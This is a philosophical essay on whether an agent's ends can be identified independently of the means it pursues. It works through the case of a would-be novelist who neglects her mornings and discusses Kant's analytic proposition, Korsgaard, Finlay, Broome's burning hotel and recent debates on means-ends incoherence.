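# Whether an agent's ends can be identified independently of the means it pursues

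## What does it mean to identify an end apart from the means?

An agent's ends are what it aims to bring about or to do, and its means are the steps that help it get there. The relation between the two is a central topic in action theory, the branch of philosophy that studies what it is to act, to intend and to act for a reason. Much of the work on this topic concerns instrumental rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines a person as instrumentally rational insofar as she adopts suitable means to her ends. That definition takes the ends as already settled. What settles them is less clear, because ordinary practice suggests two different answers. People usually work out what somebody is after by watching what she does. But they also criticise her for not doing what her own ends call for, which makes sense only if they can know her ends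 in some other way.

Nora, for example, says that her end is to finish a novel. Her job leaves her useless by evening, and she knows from trying the alternatives that she must write in the mornings to get the book done. But each morning, instead of writing, she makes coffee, reads the news, answers a few messages and goes to work. Nothing prevents her from writing, and she has not forgotten about the book. When a friend asks, she says sincerely that she is set on finishing it. The facts so far fit two explanations. Nora may have this end and be failing to act on it, or she may not have it, or no longer have it, and be wrong about herself.

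### Ends and means

The word "end" can stand for an action, such as lighting a room, or for a state of affairs, such as the room's being lit. The choice makes little difference in Nora's case. Finlay (2023), in *Against All Reason?*, treats an end as a set of possible states of affairs, any one of which would achieve it. This is useful because many different books would count as Nora's finished novel.

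A final end is one that an agent pursues for its own sake and not only for what it leads to. If Nora wants to finish the novel only to pay off a loan, then finishing it is a means. An agent can also want the same thing both as an end and as a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of a father who wants his child to do well for the child's sake, and also because he would lose sleep otherwise. Watching him help with the homework would not show which motive he was acting on, or how much each contributed.

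A means is an action or step that helps bring about an end, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several ways it can help. Flicking a switch causes the light to come on. Registering for a conference meets a precondition for attending it. Vaccination prevents an illness that might disrupt the school year. Playing one measure of a sonata is a constituent means, because it is part of playing the sonata. Constituent means make it difficult to describe ends without mentioning means. It is easy to describe a lit room without mentioning the switch, but much harder to describe finishing a particular novel without mentioning the writing of its chapters.

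A necessary means is a step without which the agent will not achieve the end. Somebody who intends to get to Alaska and refuses to fly has made no mistake if she can take a ship. When there are several routes, Finlay points out, the necessary means is to take one of them. For Nora, this means that no single morning is necessary, because if she skips Tuesday she can write on Wednesday. She needs to write on enough mornings, and a friend who looked at any single morning would find nothing wrong.

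### Desire, intention and wish

If the novel is Nora's end, she does more than like the idea of it. To desire something is to want it, whether or not one has decided to pursue it, as Nora wants to live by the sea. To intend something is to be settled on doing it, as Nora intends to visit her sister on Saturday and has turned down another invitation for that day. An idle wish is for something the wisher has no thought of bringing about, or could not bring about, such as Nora's wish that she had started writing at twenty.

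Finlay argues that having an end, unlike merely desiring something, requires commitment. People can have desires that are idle or wishful, or that they disapprove of in themselves, whereas having an end involves resolve. Finlay imagines someone who values world peace but has come to believe that the only way to get it is to slaughter half the world's population. He despairs of it and does nothing. This is not irrational, and he need not stop valuing peace. But he does not intend to bring it about, so world peace is not one of his ends in the sense that matters here.

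Intention also differs from deciding, which is momentary, and from volition, which Finlay uses to mean the actual exertion of trying. A person who decides tonight to drive to work tomorrow is not trying to drive tonight, but something persists until morning that can start the trying, and Finlay identifies this with the intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) reports a similar view from Michael Bratman, who treats intentions as elements of plans. For Bratman, even a person's strongest desire falls short of an intention, because she may not be committed to acting on it. Intentions resist reconsideration, and reasoning about means starts from them.

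Thinking well of an end is also different from adopting it. In *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, Wallace (2001) argues that people can commit themselves to ends they do not endorse, and notes that many are very skilled at putting off tasks they regard as worthy but difficult. Nora may be an example. Her high opinion of the novel does not show that she has adopted it as an end, and she may be using her mornings, quite skillfully, to avoid facing it.

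Sinhababu (2013), however, in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, defends the view that an intention is just a desire paired with a belief. If that is right, Nora has no further state of being committed, only what she wants and what she believes about how to get it. The examples above would still mark a real difference between wanting and intending, but that difference would lie in the agent's desires and beliefs, not in a separate kind of mental state.

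### Three questions in one word

To "identify" Nora's end can mean three things. It can mean saying what makes finishing the novel her end, or finding out whether it is her end. People who talk about her ends are often also asking whether she is at fault for not acting on them.

The first two are easy to confuse, and Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, finds this confusion in the economists' and decision theorists' doctrine that "preference is revealed in choice". On a modest reading, the doctrine is that choices are evidence of preferences, perhaps the best evidence there is. Hubin thinks it is really a much stronger claim, that a preference simply is a pattern of choice or a disposition to choose. A limp, by comparison, is good evidence of an injured ankle, but a person can limp without an injury, or hide one by walking carefully. Similarly, someone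 can think Nora's mornings are strong evidence against her having the end without claiming that they make it false that she has it.

The instrumental principle requires an agent to take the means she believes necessary to her end or give up the end. Keeping the end while not intending those means is instrumental irrationality. The conditions for this are fairly strict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of a dentist who believes she cannot remove a tooth without causing pain. She must intend to use her instruments, but she need not intend the pain, because the tooth will come out whether she intends the pain or not. A student who intends to earn a doctorate may not yet have formed an intention to submit the final paperwork. She trusts that she will when the time comes, and it is not clear that she has made any mistake. Nora would be in the student's position if she thought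 she could start next spring and still finish. She is instrumentally irrational only if she believes that she must already intend to write in the mornings, and does not intend to.

Even then, her fault would be incoherence among her attitudes, which is different from failing to do what she has reason to do. A madman who intends to start a nuclear war and presses the button is coherent. Whether Nora ought to be writing a novel at all is a separate question, and answering it would not identify her ends.

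### How independent?

The claim that ends are independent of means comes in different strengths, and an argument for the weakest does nothing for the strongest.

The weakest version of the claim is that ends are *independent of any particular means taken*. Two people can both aim to reach Alaska even if one flies and the other sails, and Nora could write by hand or dictate. Hardly anyone would deny this, at least when the means are not parts of the end.

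A stronger claim is that ends are independent of everything the agent actually does, so that someone could have an end and never do anything towards it. Hubin supports part of this claim with an example about Amelia, who has an overbearing mother. Amelia keeps saying things that start quarrels. She says them voluntarily and intentionally, but she is not pursuing a quarrel. In a second version, she pursues harmony, hoping that her mother will ease off and that this will lead to a healthier relationship. She wants that relationship most, but only standing up to her mother would produce it. So an agent's ends can differ from what she does, and also from what she is trying to do.

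This helps less with Nora's case than it seems to. Amelia is trying to reach her end, and she fails because she is mistaken about the means. Nora has made no such mistake. Hubin also suggests counting whatever a person values in itself as one of her ends. It is easy to accept that people value things they do nothing about, as the despairing friend of world peace does, but harder to accept that someone can be *committed* to an end without acting on it at all.

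Donald Davidson's later work gives that harder claim some support. He had once explained intention entirely through the actions people perform, but he came to accept what he called pure intending, in which the agent has not yet taken any step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who intends to write a book review but has yet to open the book. Philosophers drawing on Elizabeth Anscombe reply that to intend something is already to be under way with it, if only barely. People do say "Kieran is visiting the zoo next Thursday" before Kieran has done anything about it. George Wilson also denies that pure intending is possible, and he counts even keeping an eye out for opportunities or biding one's time as action. But it is hard to see what someone would be under way with if her whole plan were to blink at three o'clock tomorrow. And if biding one's time is enough,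 then Nora is under way with her novel while she reads the newspaper each morning, and so is anyone who merely says that she will write one someday. The book review example makes a good case that people can intend something before acting on it, but it does not show that an intention could last thirty years without any action.

The strongest claim is that ends are *independent of every disposition to take means*. A disposition is a tendency to do something in the right circumstances, and an agent can have one without ever acting on it. For example, Janet craves a mango but has none in the house and can't be bothered to go out, so she does nothing. She would get one if it were easier, and on the most widely held theory of desire, her desire consists in that tendency. If ends were independent of dispositions, an agent could have an end without any such tendency.

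Some philosophers accept that a creature could have desires without being able to act. Galen Strawson, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, finds it conceivable that creatures who never had the capacity to act could still feel pleasure and displeasure, and they would seem to want the things that would please them. Timothy Schroeder identifies desires with mechanisms of reward-based learning, which commits him to the odder possibility of a desire in a creature that can neither move nor feel. Milligan, in *Whimsical Desires*, notes that Strawson has in mind overt, public behaviour, not mental action such as doing arithmetic in one's head. Milligan also warns against defending the link between desire and disposition by saying only that the creature would act if it could. Everyone with a desire would then have the matching disposition, which would make the claim that the two go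 together trivial.

None of this carries over directly to ends. A creature that cannot act may want sunshine, but it probably cannot intend to get any. In *The Myth of Egoism*, Korsgaard (1999) follows Kant in holding that willing an end, as opposed to wishing for it or wanting it, involves determining oneself to use the means. Finlay, who disagrees with Korsgaard about nearly everything else here, holds that an intention involves a disposition to keep track of a goal in one's deliberation. So the strongest form of independence is much more plausible for desires than for intentions, and an example that supports it for desires should not be taken to support it for intentions.

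### The dilemma

Suppose Nora spends her mornings reading the news instead of working on her novel. If her conduct determines her ends, then her end in the mornings is to read the news, and she is pursuing it very efficiently. More generally, anything a person fails to pursue was never one of their ends, so nobody can ever fail to take the means to their ends. If her conduct does not determine her ends, she can have the end of finishing the novel and fail to act on it, as common sense allows. But then something other than her conduct must make finishing the novel her end, and anyone who claims it is her end needs to explain what does.

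Korsgaard (1997), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, attributes the first of these positions to David Hume. In a passage that Hubin quotes, Korsgaard says that Hume identifies a person's end with what that person wants most, and seems to treat the person's actions as the test of this. Korsgaard objects that a principle nobody can violate cannot guide anyone. Hubin doubts that Hume held this view but agrees that it is hopeless, and thinks it is even worse than its critics had noticed. The economist Amartya Sen had observed that if choices define preferences, people can hardly avoid maximising their own satisfaction, except by being inconsistent. Hubin replies that, on this definition, people cannot be inconsistent either.

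The standard example of inconsistency is someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. She will pay a dollar for each swap until she has what she started with and is three dollars poorer. Hubin compares her with Arnold, who pays a dollar to sit in a jacuzzi, another for the sauna, another for the pool, and a fourth to get back into the jacuzzi. Nobody thinks Arnold is irrational, because he wanted to spend a while in each. But his behaviour has the same pattern as hers, so if preference is nothing more than behaviour, she too must have wanted each thing for a while. An observer who calls her irrational but not him has to assume something about what she wants that her behaviour doesn't show.

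The other side of the dilemma is more appealing but has its own problem. Korsgaard suggests two ways to separate a person's ends from what he actually pursues. The first is to say that his ends are what he has reason to want. This would let Nora's critics find her at fault, but it replaces the ends she has with the ends she ought to have. The second is to say that his ends are what he "really" wants, as opposed to what he thinks he wants or wants for the moment. This is closer to what people mean when they tell Nora that she really wants to finish the book, but it is easy to misuse. Korsgaard observes that anyone who says a heroin addict does not "really want" the heroin must be using the phrase in some special sense, because in a familiar sense he obviously does. She suspects that the remark rests on an opinion about what it is rational to want. For "really" to describe the ends Nora has,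 it must refer to some fact about her.

Philosophers have proposed several accounts of what could make finishing a novel Nora's end, apart from the steps she takes towards it. One is that she sincerely says it is her end, and agents have a special authority on such matters. Another is that she has an inner state, such as an intention or a disposition, that plays the right part in causing her thoughts and actions, even on days when it loses out to something else. A third is that she committed to it in the past. Henry Sidgwick held that a resolution continues to bind until the person consciously retracts it. On this view, if Nora resolved in January to finish the book and has never retracted that resolution, finishing it is still her end in June. Finally, according to interpretationism, an agent has whatever beliefs and ends the best overall account of its behaviour assigns to it. That account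 has to explain what Nora says to her friend as well as the coffee and the news.

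## Can someone will an end and knowingly refuse the means?

Nora's friend can accuse her of instrumental irrationality only if a person can keep an end while knowingly refusing the means to it. If nobody can do that, then her wasted mornings, at least once she believes she must start writing now, show that she has given up the novel or never had it as an end. Much of the argument about whether anyone can knowingly refuse the means to an end they still hold goes back to one sentence by Immanuel Kant.

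### Kant's analytic proposition

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant writes that anyone who wills an end also wills the indispensable means in his power, "so far as reason has decisive influence on his actions". Willing here is close to intending. Kant calls the proposition analytic, meaning that the concept of willing an end contains the concept of willing the means. He reasons that someone who wills a thing, unlike someone who merely wants it, thinks of himself as the cause that will bring it about, and a cause has to work through some means.

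Kant uses this proposition to explain hypothetical imperatives, which are requirements people have because of their ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "If you intend to go to law school, take the LSAT" (the entrance test). But Kant also holds that an imperative makes sense only for a will that can disobey it. Ordering bachelors to be unmarried, for example, would be pointless because no bachelor can be married. If willing the means is part of willing the end, it is hard to see how anyone could disobey a hypothetical imperative.

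Most interpreters avoid this difficulty by appealing to the phrase about reason. On their normative reading, a fully rational person who wills the end also wills the means, so the rest of us *ought* to. This makes disobedience possible, but the requirement is hard to state exactly. Suppose a poisoner wills his victim's death but won't buy the poison. If he ought to will the means because he has the end, reason requires him to buy the poison, which Kant thinks reason forbids. If he ought *either* to will the means *or* to drop the end, he can comply by letting his victim live. But an either-or requirement applies to everyone, whatever their ends, and Kant reserves that status for the categorical imperative, his supreme principle of morality. Korsgaard (2024), in *How We Can Be Free*, accepts that the general principle is not hypothetical. She treats it as part of the logic of practical reason,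 which people use to work out what in particular they must do.

Wooram Lee (2018), in *Willing the End Means Willing the Means*, argues that Kant is describing what it is to will an end, and that interpreters are mistaken to look for an "ought" in his claim. On this reading, a person who wills an end wills to do whatever is necessary for it, even if she does not know what that is. Once she knows, willing "whatever is necessary" is the same as willing that particular step, so if she does not will the step, she does not will the end. Lee takes the phrase about reason's influence to allow for ignorance, because Kant holds that finding the means is a function of reason. Hypothetical imperatives then serve as information. Kant himself remarks that a doctor's instructions for curing a man and a poisoner's for killing him are of equal worth, since each serves its purpose perfectly, and he later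 describes a rule such as "anyone who wants bread must build a mill" as theoretical.

The lines that follow Kant's claim fit this reading well. In them he says that if I *know* that only a certain action will produce an effect, and I fully will the effect, then I will the action. The word "fully" is more awkward for Lee, because it suggests that people can also will an effect less than fully. *The Analytic Proposition Underlying Kantian Hypothetical Imperatives* (2017) objects that a different reading, on which Kant is describing how an ideal agent works, leaves out the first person, since the concept Kant analyses is "I will". The article concludes that analysing this concept shows only that hypothetical imperatives are possible, and that deriving an actual imperative takes a further step.

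Even if Lee is right about Kant, Kant may have been wrong about willing.

### A principle that nobody can break

In *The Myth of Egoism*, Korsgaard argues that people must be able to knowingly refuse the means to their ends, because otherwise there would be no instrumental principle.

Her first premise is that making a mistake is different from being irrational. A woman who adds vermouth and olives to a glass of white vinegar, believing it is vodka, has made a mistake, but there is nothing wrong with her will, and her action makes sense given what she believes. She would violate a principle of practical reason only if she went against it by her own judgment.

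The second premise describes the view Korsgaard is attacking. On that view, whenever someone fails to take the means to an end, we can conclude either that he doesn't really want the end or that he is wrong about how to get it. If we prove to him that the action would promote his end, he will be motivated to do it.

Her third premise is that neither of these people violates the instrumental principle. The principle doesn't apply to someone who doesn't want the end, and someone who is wrong about the means is like the woman with the vinegar. It follows that nobody ever violates the principle by their own judgment, and that the principle merely describes how beliefs about means affect people.

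Korsgaard's last premise is that such a description cannot support an "ought". "You ought to see a dentist about that tooth" would mean only that you would be motivated to go if you understood what the visit would do for you. We use the same "ought" when we say someone who left the office an hour ago ought to be home by now. If he isn't home, our prediction was wrong, but he has not necessarily done anything wrong. Being predictable also doesn't make behaviour rational. If people reliably cried and stamped their feet when criticised, we would not conclude that reason required them to.

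I think this argument works, but it shows only that if the instrumental principle is a genuine requirement, then people can keep an end and knowingly refuse the means. Someone who finds such refusal inconceivable can accept every step and conclude, as Finlay does, that there is no such requirement.

### Willing as commitment

If a person can will an end and refuse the means, Korsgaard still has to explain what willing an end is. *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* argues that the instrumental principle gets its authority from the agent's own autonomy. On this view, to will an end is to commit yourself to realising it, and so to taking the means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this leaves room for irrationality because willing an end consists in having the commitment, which a person can fail to honour. If I promise to return your book on Friday and then keep it,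 the promise still binds me, which is why you can complain. Similarly, Nora committed herself to the mornings by willing the novel, and she is letting herself down.

Korsgaard also compares the principles of reason to the rules of English grammar, which describe what people do insofar as they are speaking English. Speaking English means being guided by those rules, though presumably a person can break one and still be speaking English, only badly. But some of Korsgaard's remarks are stricter. She says in *The Myth of Egoism* that "you are not willing the end at all" unless you determine yourself to use the means, and in *How We Can Be Free* that conformity to hypothetical imperatives is constitutive of action. Taken literally, these remarks come close to Wooram Lee's version of Kant and would make knowing refusal impossible. Her argument against the view that nobody can break the principle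 needs the looser version, on which willing is like promising.

The comparison with promising also has a weak point. If I promise to return your book, I can't release myself from the promise, but Nora can give up her novel at any time without telling anyone. If her commitment is still in force while she reads the news, something more than her never having consciously retracted it must make that true. Finlay imagines having resolved as a child never to force his future children to eat vegetables. He has never disowned this resolution, yet he is obviously not irrational when he insists that his daughter eat hers.

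### Hume and Finlay

David Hume argued that no action can be contrary to reason. He held that reason discovers truth and falsehood. Beliefs can be true or false because they represent the world, but passions, intentions and actions don't represent anything, so they can neither agree nor conflict with reason. If I stay on the wrong road because I think it goes to Memphis, the fault is in my belief about the road.

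According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Korsgaard reads Hume as a sceptic about all practical reason. This is more radical than the view people often credit to him, that instrumental rationality is the only kind of practical rationality. Finlay agrees with Korsgaard's reading. He knows of no passage where Hume explicitly says that neglecting the means is not contrary to reason, but he thinks Hume's general argument clearly implies this. Korsgaard considers it a defect in Hume's position, while Finlay sets out to defend it.

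Finlay does not rest his case on Hume's definition of reason. He proposes two tests for any requirement of pure reason. Under the *possible violation* test, it must be at least logically possible to act against the requirement. Under the *reasonable expectation* test, the requirement must be so evidently reasonable that nobody could intelligibly challenge it. He then looks for a version of the instrumental norm that passes both, starting from the way people ordinarily talk:

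- **IN(1):** If you desire an end and an action is a means to it, you ought to do the action.
- **IN(2):** If you desire an end and believe that an action is the necessary means and that you can perform it, you ought to do the action.
- **IN(3):** If you desire an end at a given time and believe then that an action you can perform is the necessary means, you ought at that time to try to do the action or stop desiring the end.
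- **IN(4):** If you intend an end at a given time and believe then that an action you can perform is the necessary means, you ought at that time to intend the action or stop intending the end.

The first three fail the test of reasonable expectation. IN(1) would require you to perform superhuman feats, use means you have never heard of, and take every one of several alternative routes. IN(2) would count you as irrational if you tried to act but fell over because somebody had tied your shoelaces together. It also implies that if a man wants to give his wife a sapphire ring and finds he could get one only by stealing it, he ought to steal it, when the reasonable thing is to give up the plan. IN(3) lets him give up the plan, but it requires him to stop *wanting* to give her a ring, and people can't stop wanting things at will. It would also make someone who despairs of world peace irrational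 for still valuing it.

Moving from desire to intention solves this and also deals with timing. If on Monday I intend an end whose means I can only take on Thursday, I can't be at fault on Monday for not trying to take them, but I can be at fault for not intending to. Finlay argues that to intend to do something now is already to be trying to do it, so a person can't comply with IN(4) by intending to act now and then just sitting there. Someone can intend to act without yet trying only when the action lies in the future.

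Finlay thinks that IN(4) is what people mean by instrumental rationality, and that it is plainly reasonable, but he argues that nobody can violate it. On his view, intending an end and intending the necessary means to it both consist in intending to act so as to bring about the end. They are two partial descriptions of one intention, so nobody can intend the end without intending the means. To the objection that someone could intend to kill Bob without being committed to any preparatory steps, Finlay answers that this person has only a conditional intention, to kill Bob if a suitable situation comes up. Similarly, Nora may intend to write her novel only if she is ever given a free year.

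So far this shows only that Nora intends to do *whatever* is necessary. It does not follow that she intends to write in the mornings, even if she believes that this is necessary. In Finlay's example, he wants to spot the kitten on the floor so that he won't step on it in the dark, and he believes that he must turn on the light. He also believes that turning on the light will startle the fish, and that these are the same action. He intends to turn on the light but not to startle the fish. So a person can intend an action under one description and not under another, even when she knows that both descriptions fit.

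Finlay argues that someone who intends an end also intends the means he believes necessary, because intending a goal disposes him to keep track of it in deliberation. Finlay compares this to automatic targeting. Suppose a man turns on a light to see a kitten, knowing that this may startle a fish. If the light fails, he will look for another way to light the room, but if the fish sleeps through it, he won't look for another way to startle it. His belief about means picks out the feature of his action that matters causally. As long as he believes that he has to light the room to see the kitten, his efforts to do what is necessary will "of necessity track the goal of turning on the light". On Finlay's view, he therefore intends to turn it on.

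### Does an intention have to track the means?

This explains well why we don't intend every side effect we foresee, but I don't think it shows that a person *must* intend the means.

One problem is that dispositions can fail to operate. A fragile glass won't break when dropped if it is packed in enough foam. If intending the novel is a disposition to track it, we should expect Nora's deliberation to settle on writing in the mornings, but tiredness or dread could get in the way. Finlay might reply that intending the means is also only a disposition, which Nora could have while she reads the news. But it is now morning, and on his own account intending to write now means trying to write now. Since she isn't trying, he has to say that she doesn't intend to write, and therefore doesn't intend the novel. That last step follows only if nothing can block the disposition, and he has not shown that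 intentions are dispositions of that kind.

Someone who believes that it is raining, and that if it is raining then the ground is wet, would normally conclude that the ground is wet. But, as Korsgaard says about this pattern of inference, that conclusion is not inevitable. She has to put the two beliefs together, and she may not do it. If people can fail to draw conclusions from their beliefs, it would be surprising if they could never fail to draw conclusions from their intentions.

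Finlay's argument looks much stronger when the refusal is completely explicit. Wooram Lee imagines someone who announces that he shall build muscle, that he knows he needs regular exercise to do it, and that he shan't exercise. It is very hard to see him as intending to build muscle. Similarly, if someone considers both premises about the rain together and still won't accept that the ground is wet, we may doubt that she believes them. But most behaviour that people call irrational is less explicit than this.

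Finlay considers intentions that a person has while thinking about something else. He suggests that someone who fails to act on such an intention may have forgotten it, or may not really intend the end at that moment. Forgetting doesn't explain Nora's case, because she remembers the novel. And if an intention is a disposition, hers should not disappear just because she is thinking about something else.

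Explaining such failures by mistaken beliefs also raises a difficulty. Suppose Nora tells herself that mornings aren't so important after all. Finlay could say that she no longer believes the means is necessary, and so isn't violating any requirement. Korsgaard thinks that often the will fails first, and the person then comes up with a belief to excuse the failure. She compares this to people who do something odd because of a post-hypnotic suggestion. When asked why they did it, they invent a plausible reason and believe it, rather than admit that they don't know. If Nora's new belief about mornings arose this way, it doesn't explain why she failed to write.

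### The burning hotel

John Broome offers an apparently straightforward counterexample to Hume. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a man knows that his hotel is on fire and that he can escape only if he intends to go through the open window. He intends to live, but he sits on the windowsill, singing happily, until the fire kills him. He has no false beliefs, yet he seems as irrational as anyone could be.

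On Korsgaard's view, the man has committed himself to living and is failing to do what that requires. Finlay would say that he no longer intends to live, although he may still wish to. The example can't settle this, because Broome stipulates that the man intends to live. Someone watching from the street would see that he could easily escape but prefers to sing, and would probably conclude that he had lost his mind or wanted to die.

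The singing further weakens Broome's claim that the man on the windowsill still intends to live. Joseph Raz, whom Finlay quotes, thinks that people can keep ends they fail to pursue, but that feelings of conflict, guilt and remorse help to show whether they still have them. Broome's man has no such feelings, so anyone who accepts Raz's criterion should say that he has stopped intending to live. Finlay is not persuaded by the criterion, since people can also feel guilty about ends that they merely desire or think they should have adopted.

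We could change the example so that the man is weeping, phoning his wife about their plans for next week, and clutching the window frame. It is then much more plausible that he intends to live, but less clear that he *can* go through the window, and Kant's claim covers only means that are in a person's power. Also, until his last chance to get out, he can sing another verse without giving up anything necessary to his survival. So a convincing counterexample needs a man who plainly still intends to live, is able to move, knows that this is his last chance, and doesn't take it. Such a man may be possible, but Broome has not described him in enough detail to show it.

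Finlay can still agree that the singing man is irrational in the ordinary sense. Following Hume, he suggests that we call people irrational when a fleeting or violent passion overrides their calm and stable desires. His example is a football player who loses his temper and commits a foul that costs his team the match. The singing man presumably has a stable desire to live and is acting against it on a whim, so he can be irrational in this sense even if he no longer intends to live.

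### Unendorsed ends and single lapses

Some people who agree with Korsgaard that knowing refusal is possible still object to her commitment view. She holds that to will an end you must see it as good in some way and think there is a reason to pursue it. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, she even concludes that the instrumental principle binds us only if other principles determine which ends we should adopt.

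Wallace thinks that this ties willing too closely to approval. In a spiteful mood, he says, he might resolve to burn all his roommate's books without believing that it would be good or justified. This is a real resolution, with a goal that he could fall short of, for instance by overlooking the cookbooks in the kitchen. Korsgaard replies that to stay committed through distraction and weakness, he must be able to tell himself why he is doing it. Wallace answers that he can tell himself he has resolved to do it, and he need not think that this justifies burning the books. People sometimes persist in such projects despite obstacles. Someone who thinks she shouldn't buy a bottle of rum may go out for one anyway, find the first shop closed and the second out of stock, and keep looking.

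Wallace admits that ends like these are a poor basis for long-term plans, since it is odd to plan around an intention you hope not to carry out. But they are still a problem for Korsgaard. If the rum buyer believed she had to drive to a third shop, but sat in her car without intending to drive there, she would be incoherent in the same way as Nora. So the commitment that matters can't be endorsement of the end.

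He explains her mistake differently, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He thinks that intending an end involves believing you can achieve it. Suppose Nora knows that she doesn't intend to write in the mornings, and believes that she can't finish the novel without that intention. It follows that she can't finish it. But because she intends to finish it, she also believes that she can. Either her beliefs contradict each other or she has failed to draw an obvious conclusion. On this account, instrumental irrationality is possible, and it is a fault whether or not she approves of her end.

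But the explanation depends on her knowing what she doesn't intend, and people can be wrong about that. It also doesn't easily fit Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a man who is certain that he will break down under torture but is determined not to. Richard Holton uses the example to argue that a person can intend something without regarding it as a live possibility.

Korsgaard's second argument is about agency. If I *always* let timidity, idleness or depression put me off, she says, then I never really will an end. There would be no difference between my will and whatever impulse was strongest, and I would not exist as an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Niko Kolodny and Robert Shaver's objection that a single lapse doesn't threaten anyone's agency, so the argument gives me no reason to take the means on any particular occasion. Finlay compares the resulting advice to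 being told to brush your teeth, which you can ignore quite often without much harm.

I think the objection defeats the claim that we must always comply. But if someone who never follows through on anything has no ends, then having ends depends to some extent on acting for them. A person who usually follows through could still have one end that she neglects. So on this argument, Nora can will her novel, as long as she keeps her appointments and visits her sister on Saturdays.

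### The debate about means-ends incoherence

In recent work, philosophers usually assume that people can be incoherent in this way, and ask what is wrong with it. Byeong Lee (2025), in *Brunero's Non-Normative Disjunctivism and Means-Ends Reasoning*, gives the example of someone who intends to visit Venice and believes he must buy a ticket, but does not intend to buy one.

Lee argues against John Brunero, who claimed in a 2020 book that such a person is irrational but need not be going against any reason. Brunero thinks that beliefs and intentions have constitutive aims, in the way that a liver has the function of filtering blood. A belief aims at truth, and an intention aims at controlling action. Either the belief or the intention of the would-be visitor to Venice must fail in its aim. If he does need to intend to buy a ticket, his intention to go won't succeed, and if he doesn't, his belief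 that he does is false. Either way, his attitudes aren't working properly, but it doesn't follow that he has a *reason* to be coherent. Others, including Kolodny and Raz, go further and regard the requirement to be coherent as a myth.

Lee replies that the requirement is genuine and that we ought to comply with it. "I shall visit Venice; buying a ticket is necessary for that; so I shall buy a ticket" is valid practical reasoning, because if the ticket is necessary, the speaker can't carry out the intention to visit Venice without carrying out the intention to buy one. Someone who accepts the premises but won't draw the conclusion is open to criticism, just as he would be if he refused to draw a valid conclusion from his beliefs. This is a fair account of what the critic can appeal to, but it doesn't show that anyone can accept the premises and still refuse the conclusion, so it gives Finlay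 no reason to change his mind.

Brunero describes Professor Henri Liable, who plans to have his new course certified and knows that he would have to contact some administrators to do it, but does not intend to contact them. Henri benefits from this incoherence because his department chair reliably detects his plan and thinks well of him for it, while his failure to follow through keeps him from being given more work. Lee answers that a violation can benefit the agent and still be a violation. But the example also assumes that the chair can tell what Henri intends even though Henri doesn't intend the necessary means. Brunero would need to say what the chair is detecting, and Finlay would say that it is only a wish.

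Kieran Setiya gives another example, of a man who can't get rid of his intention to smoke or his belief that he must buy cigarettes to do so, but who doesn't intend to buy any. If he ought to be coherent, it seems he ought to buy cigarettes, even if smoking will kill him. Lee replies that he can deny that he ought to smoke. I find the psychology harder to accept than the ethics. If the man's intention to smoke is so strong that he can't give it up, I'd expect it to make him intend to buy cigarettes.

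Brunero distinguishes an intention like this from a wish. On his view, part of intending an end is feeling pressure to intend the necessary means when someone points out that you don't. A person can resist this pressure, so she can knowingly refuse the means and still intend the end, but she can't be wholly indifferent. If Nora's friend mentions the mornings and Nora winces, changes the subject or starts making excuses, she may still intend to finish the novel. If she cheerfully agrees that she will never write in the mornings and feels no pressure to change anything, on Brunero's account she doesn't intend to finish it, however sincerely she says she does.

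## Does failing to take the means show that the end was abandoned?

If Nora winces when her friend mentions the mornings, she may still intend to finish the novel. But a wince is weak evidence compared with several months of writing nothing, and her friend might conclude that finishing the novel is no longer her end. The empty mornings could also have other explanations, and each would show in different ways in the rest of her life.

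### Other reasons for an idle morning

- She forgot. In that case a reminder should send her to her desk, without her having to think again about whether she wants to write a novel.
- She is wrong about the means. Perhaps she thinks that reading other people's novels counts as working on her own. She will then spend her mornings reading, and stop when somebody talks her out of it.
- She believes that tomorrow will do. If so, she should have some idea of when it will be too late, and start as that date approaches. If the date moves whenever she gets near it, the belief looks more like an excuse.
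- Her will is weak. She sits down to write, gives in to the news, and regrets it by lunchtime. She may have taken precautions against herself, such as a program that blocks the news sites.
- She is depressed or afraid. Depression would probably affect much else besides the novel. Fear would keep her away from particular steps, such as showing anyone a chapter.
- The end has no deadline. A few idle months mean little in a ten-year project, so her friend should compare the manuscript with last year's, not last week's.

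If Nora has abandoned the novel, none of the remedies will work. She will hear the reminder, agree about the means and the date, feel well, and still not write. She may also sign up for a morning class without feeling that she has lost anything.

Depression is the hardest of these to use as evidence. Finlay points out that depression and violent passion often make people abandon stable ends, at least temporarily. So a diagnosis of depression would explain why Nora isn't writing, but it wouldn't show whether she still has the end. If she returned to the manuscript after recovering, she might have kept the end all along, or she might have abandoned it and adopted it again.

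Fear is an easier case, because it can keep an agent from taking one means while leaving her free to pursue others. Brunero (2023), in *The extended theory of instrumental rationality and means-ends coherence*, describes Patty, a philosophy chair who wants the dean's permission to hire a logician. The mathematics department offers her one of its posts, and she only has to walk over and collect the paperwork. But she has an intense phobia of Mathematics Hall and refuses to go. Instead she lobbies a committee and writes a detailed request, without knowing whether either will work. Patty plainly still wants the hire, since she keeps working for it in other ways and avoids only the step she fears.

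Sergio Tenenbaum, whose theory Brunero is criticising, holds that someone unwilling to take the means she knows to be sufficient must revise her end, perhaps from making a hire to *trying* to make one. Brunero objects that Patty would say she was pursuing a hire, and that an observer who saw her succeed would agree. In *Rational Powers in Interaction* (2023), Tenenbaum replies that much depends on what the phobia does. It might take away her control, give her a false belief that the building is dangerous, or make the visit so unpleasant that she adopts avoiding it as a further end. She could still be interested in hiring a logician in all three cases.

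### The smoker

Finlay discusses a man who has resolved to give up smoking and then lights a cigarette. The man hasn't refused a necessary means, because he could still give up tomorrow, and Finlay thinks that knowing this helps make the addiction so hard to escape. Finlay then changes the example so that the man resolves never to smoke again, starting immediately. When he is tempted, he now knows that a single cigarette would defeat his end.

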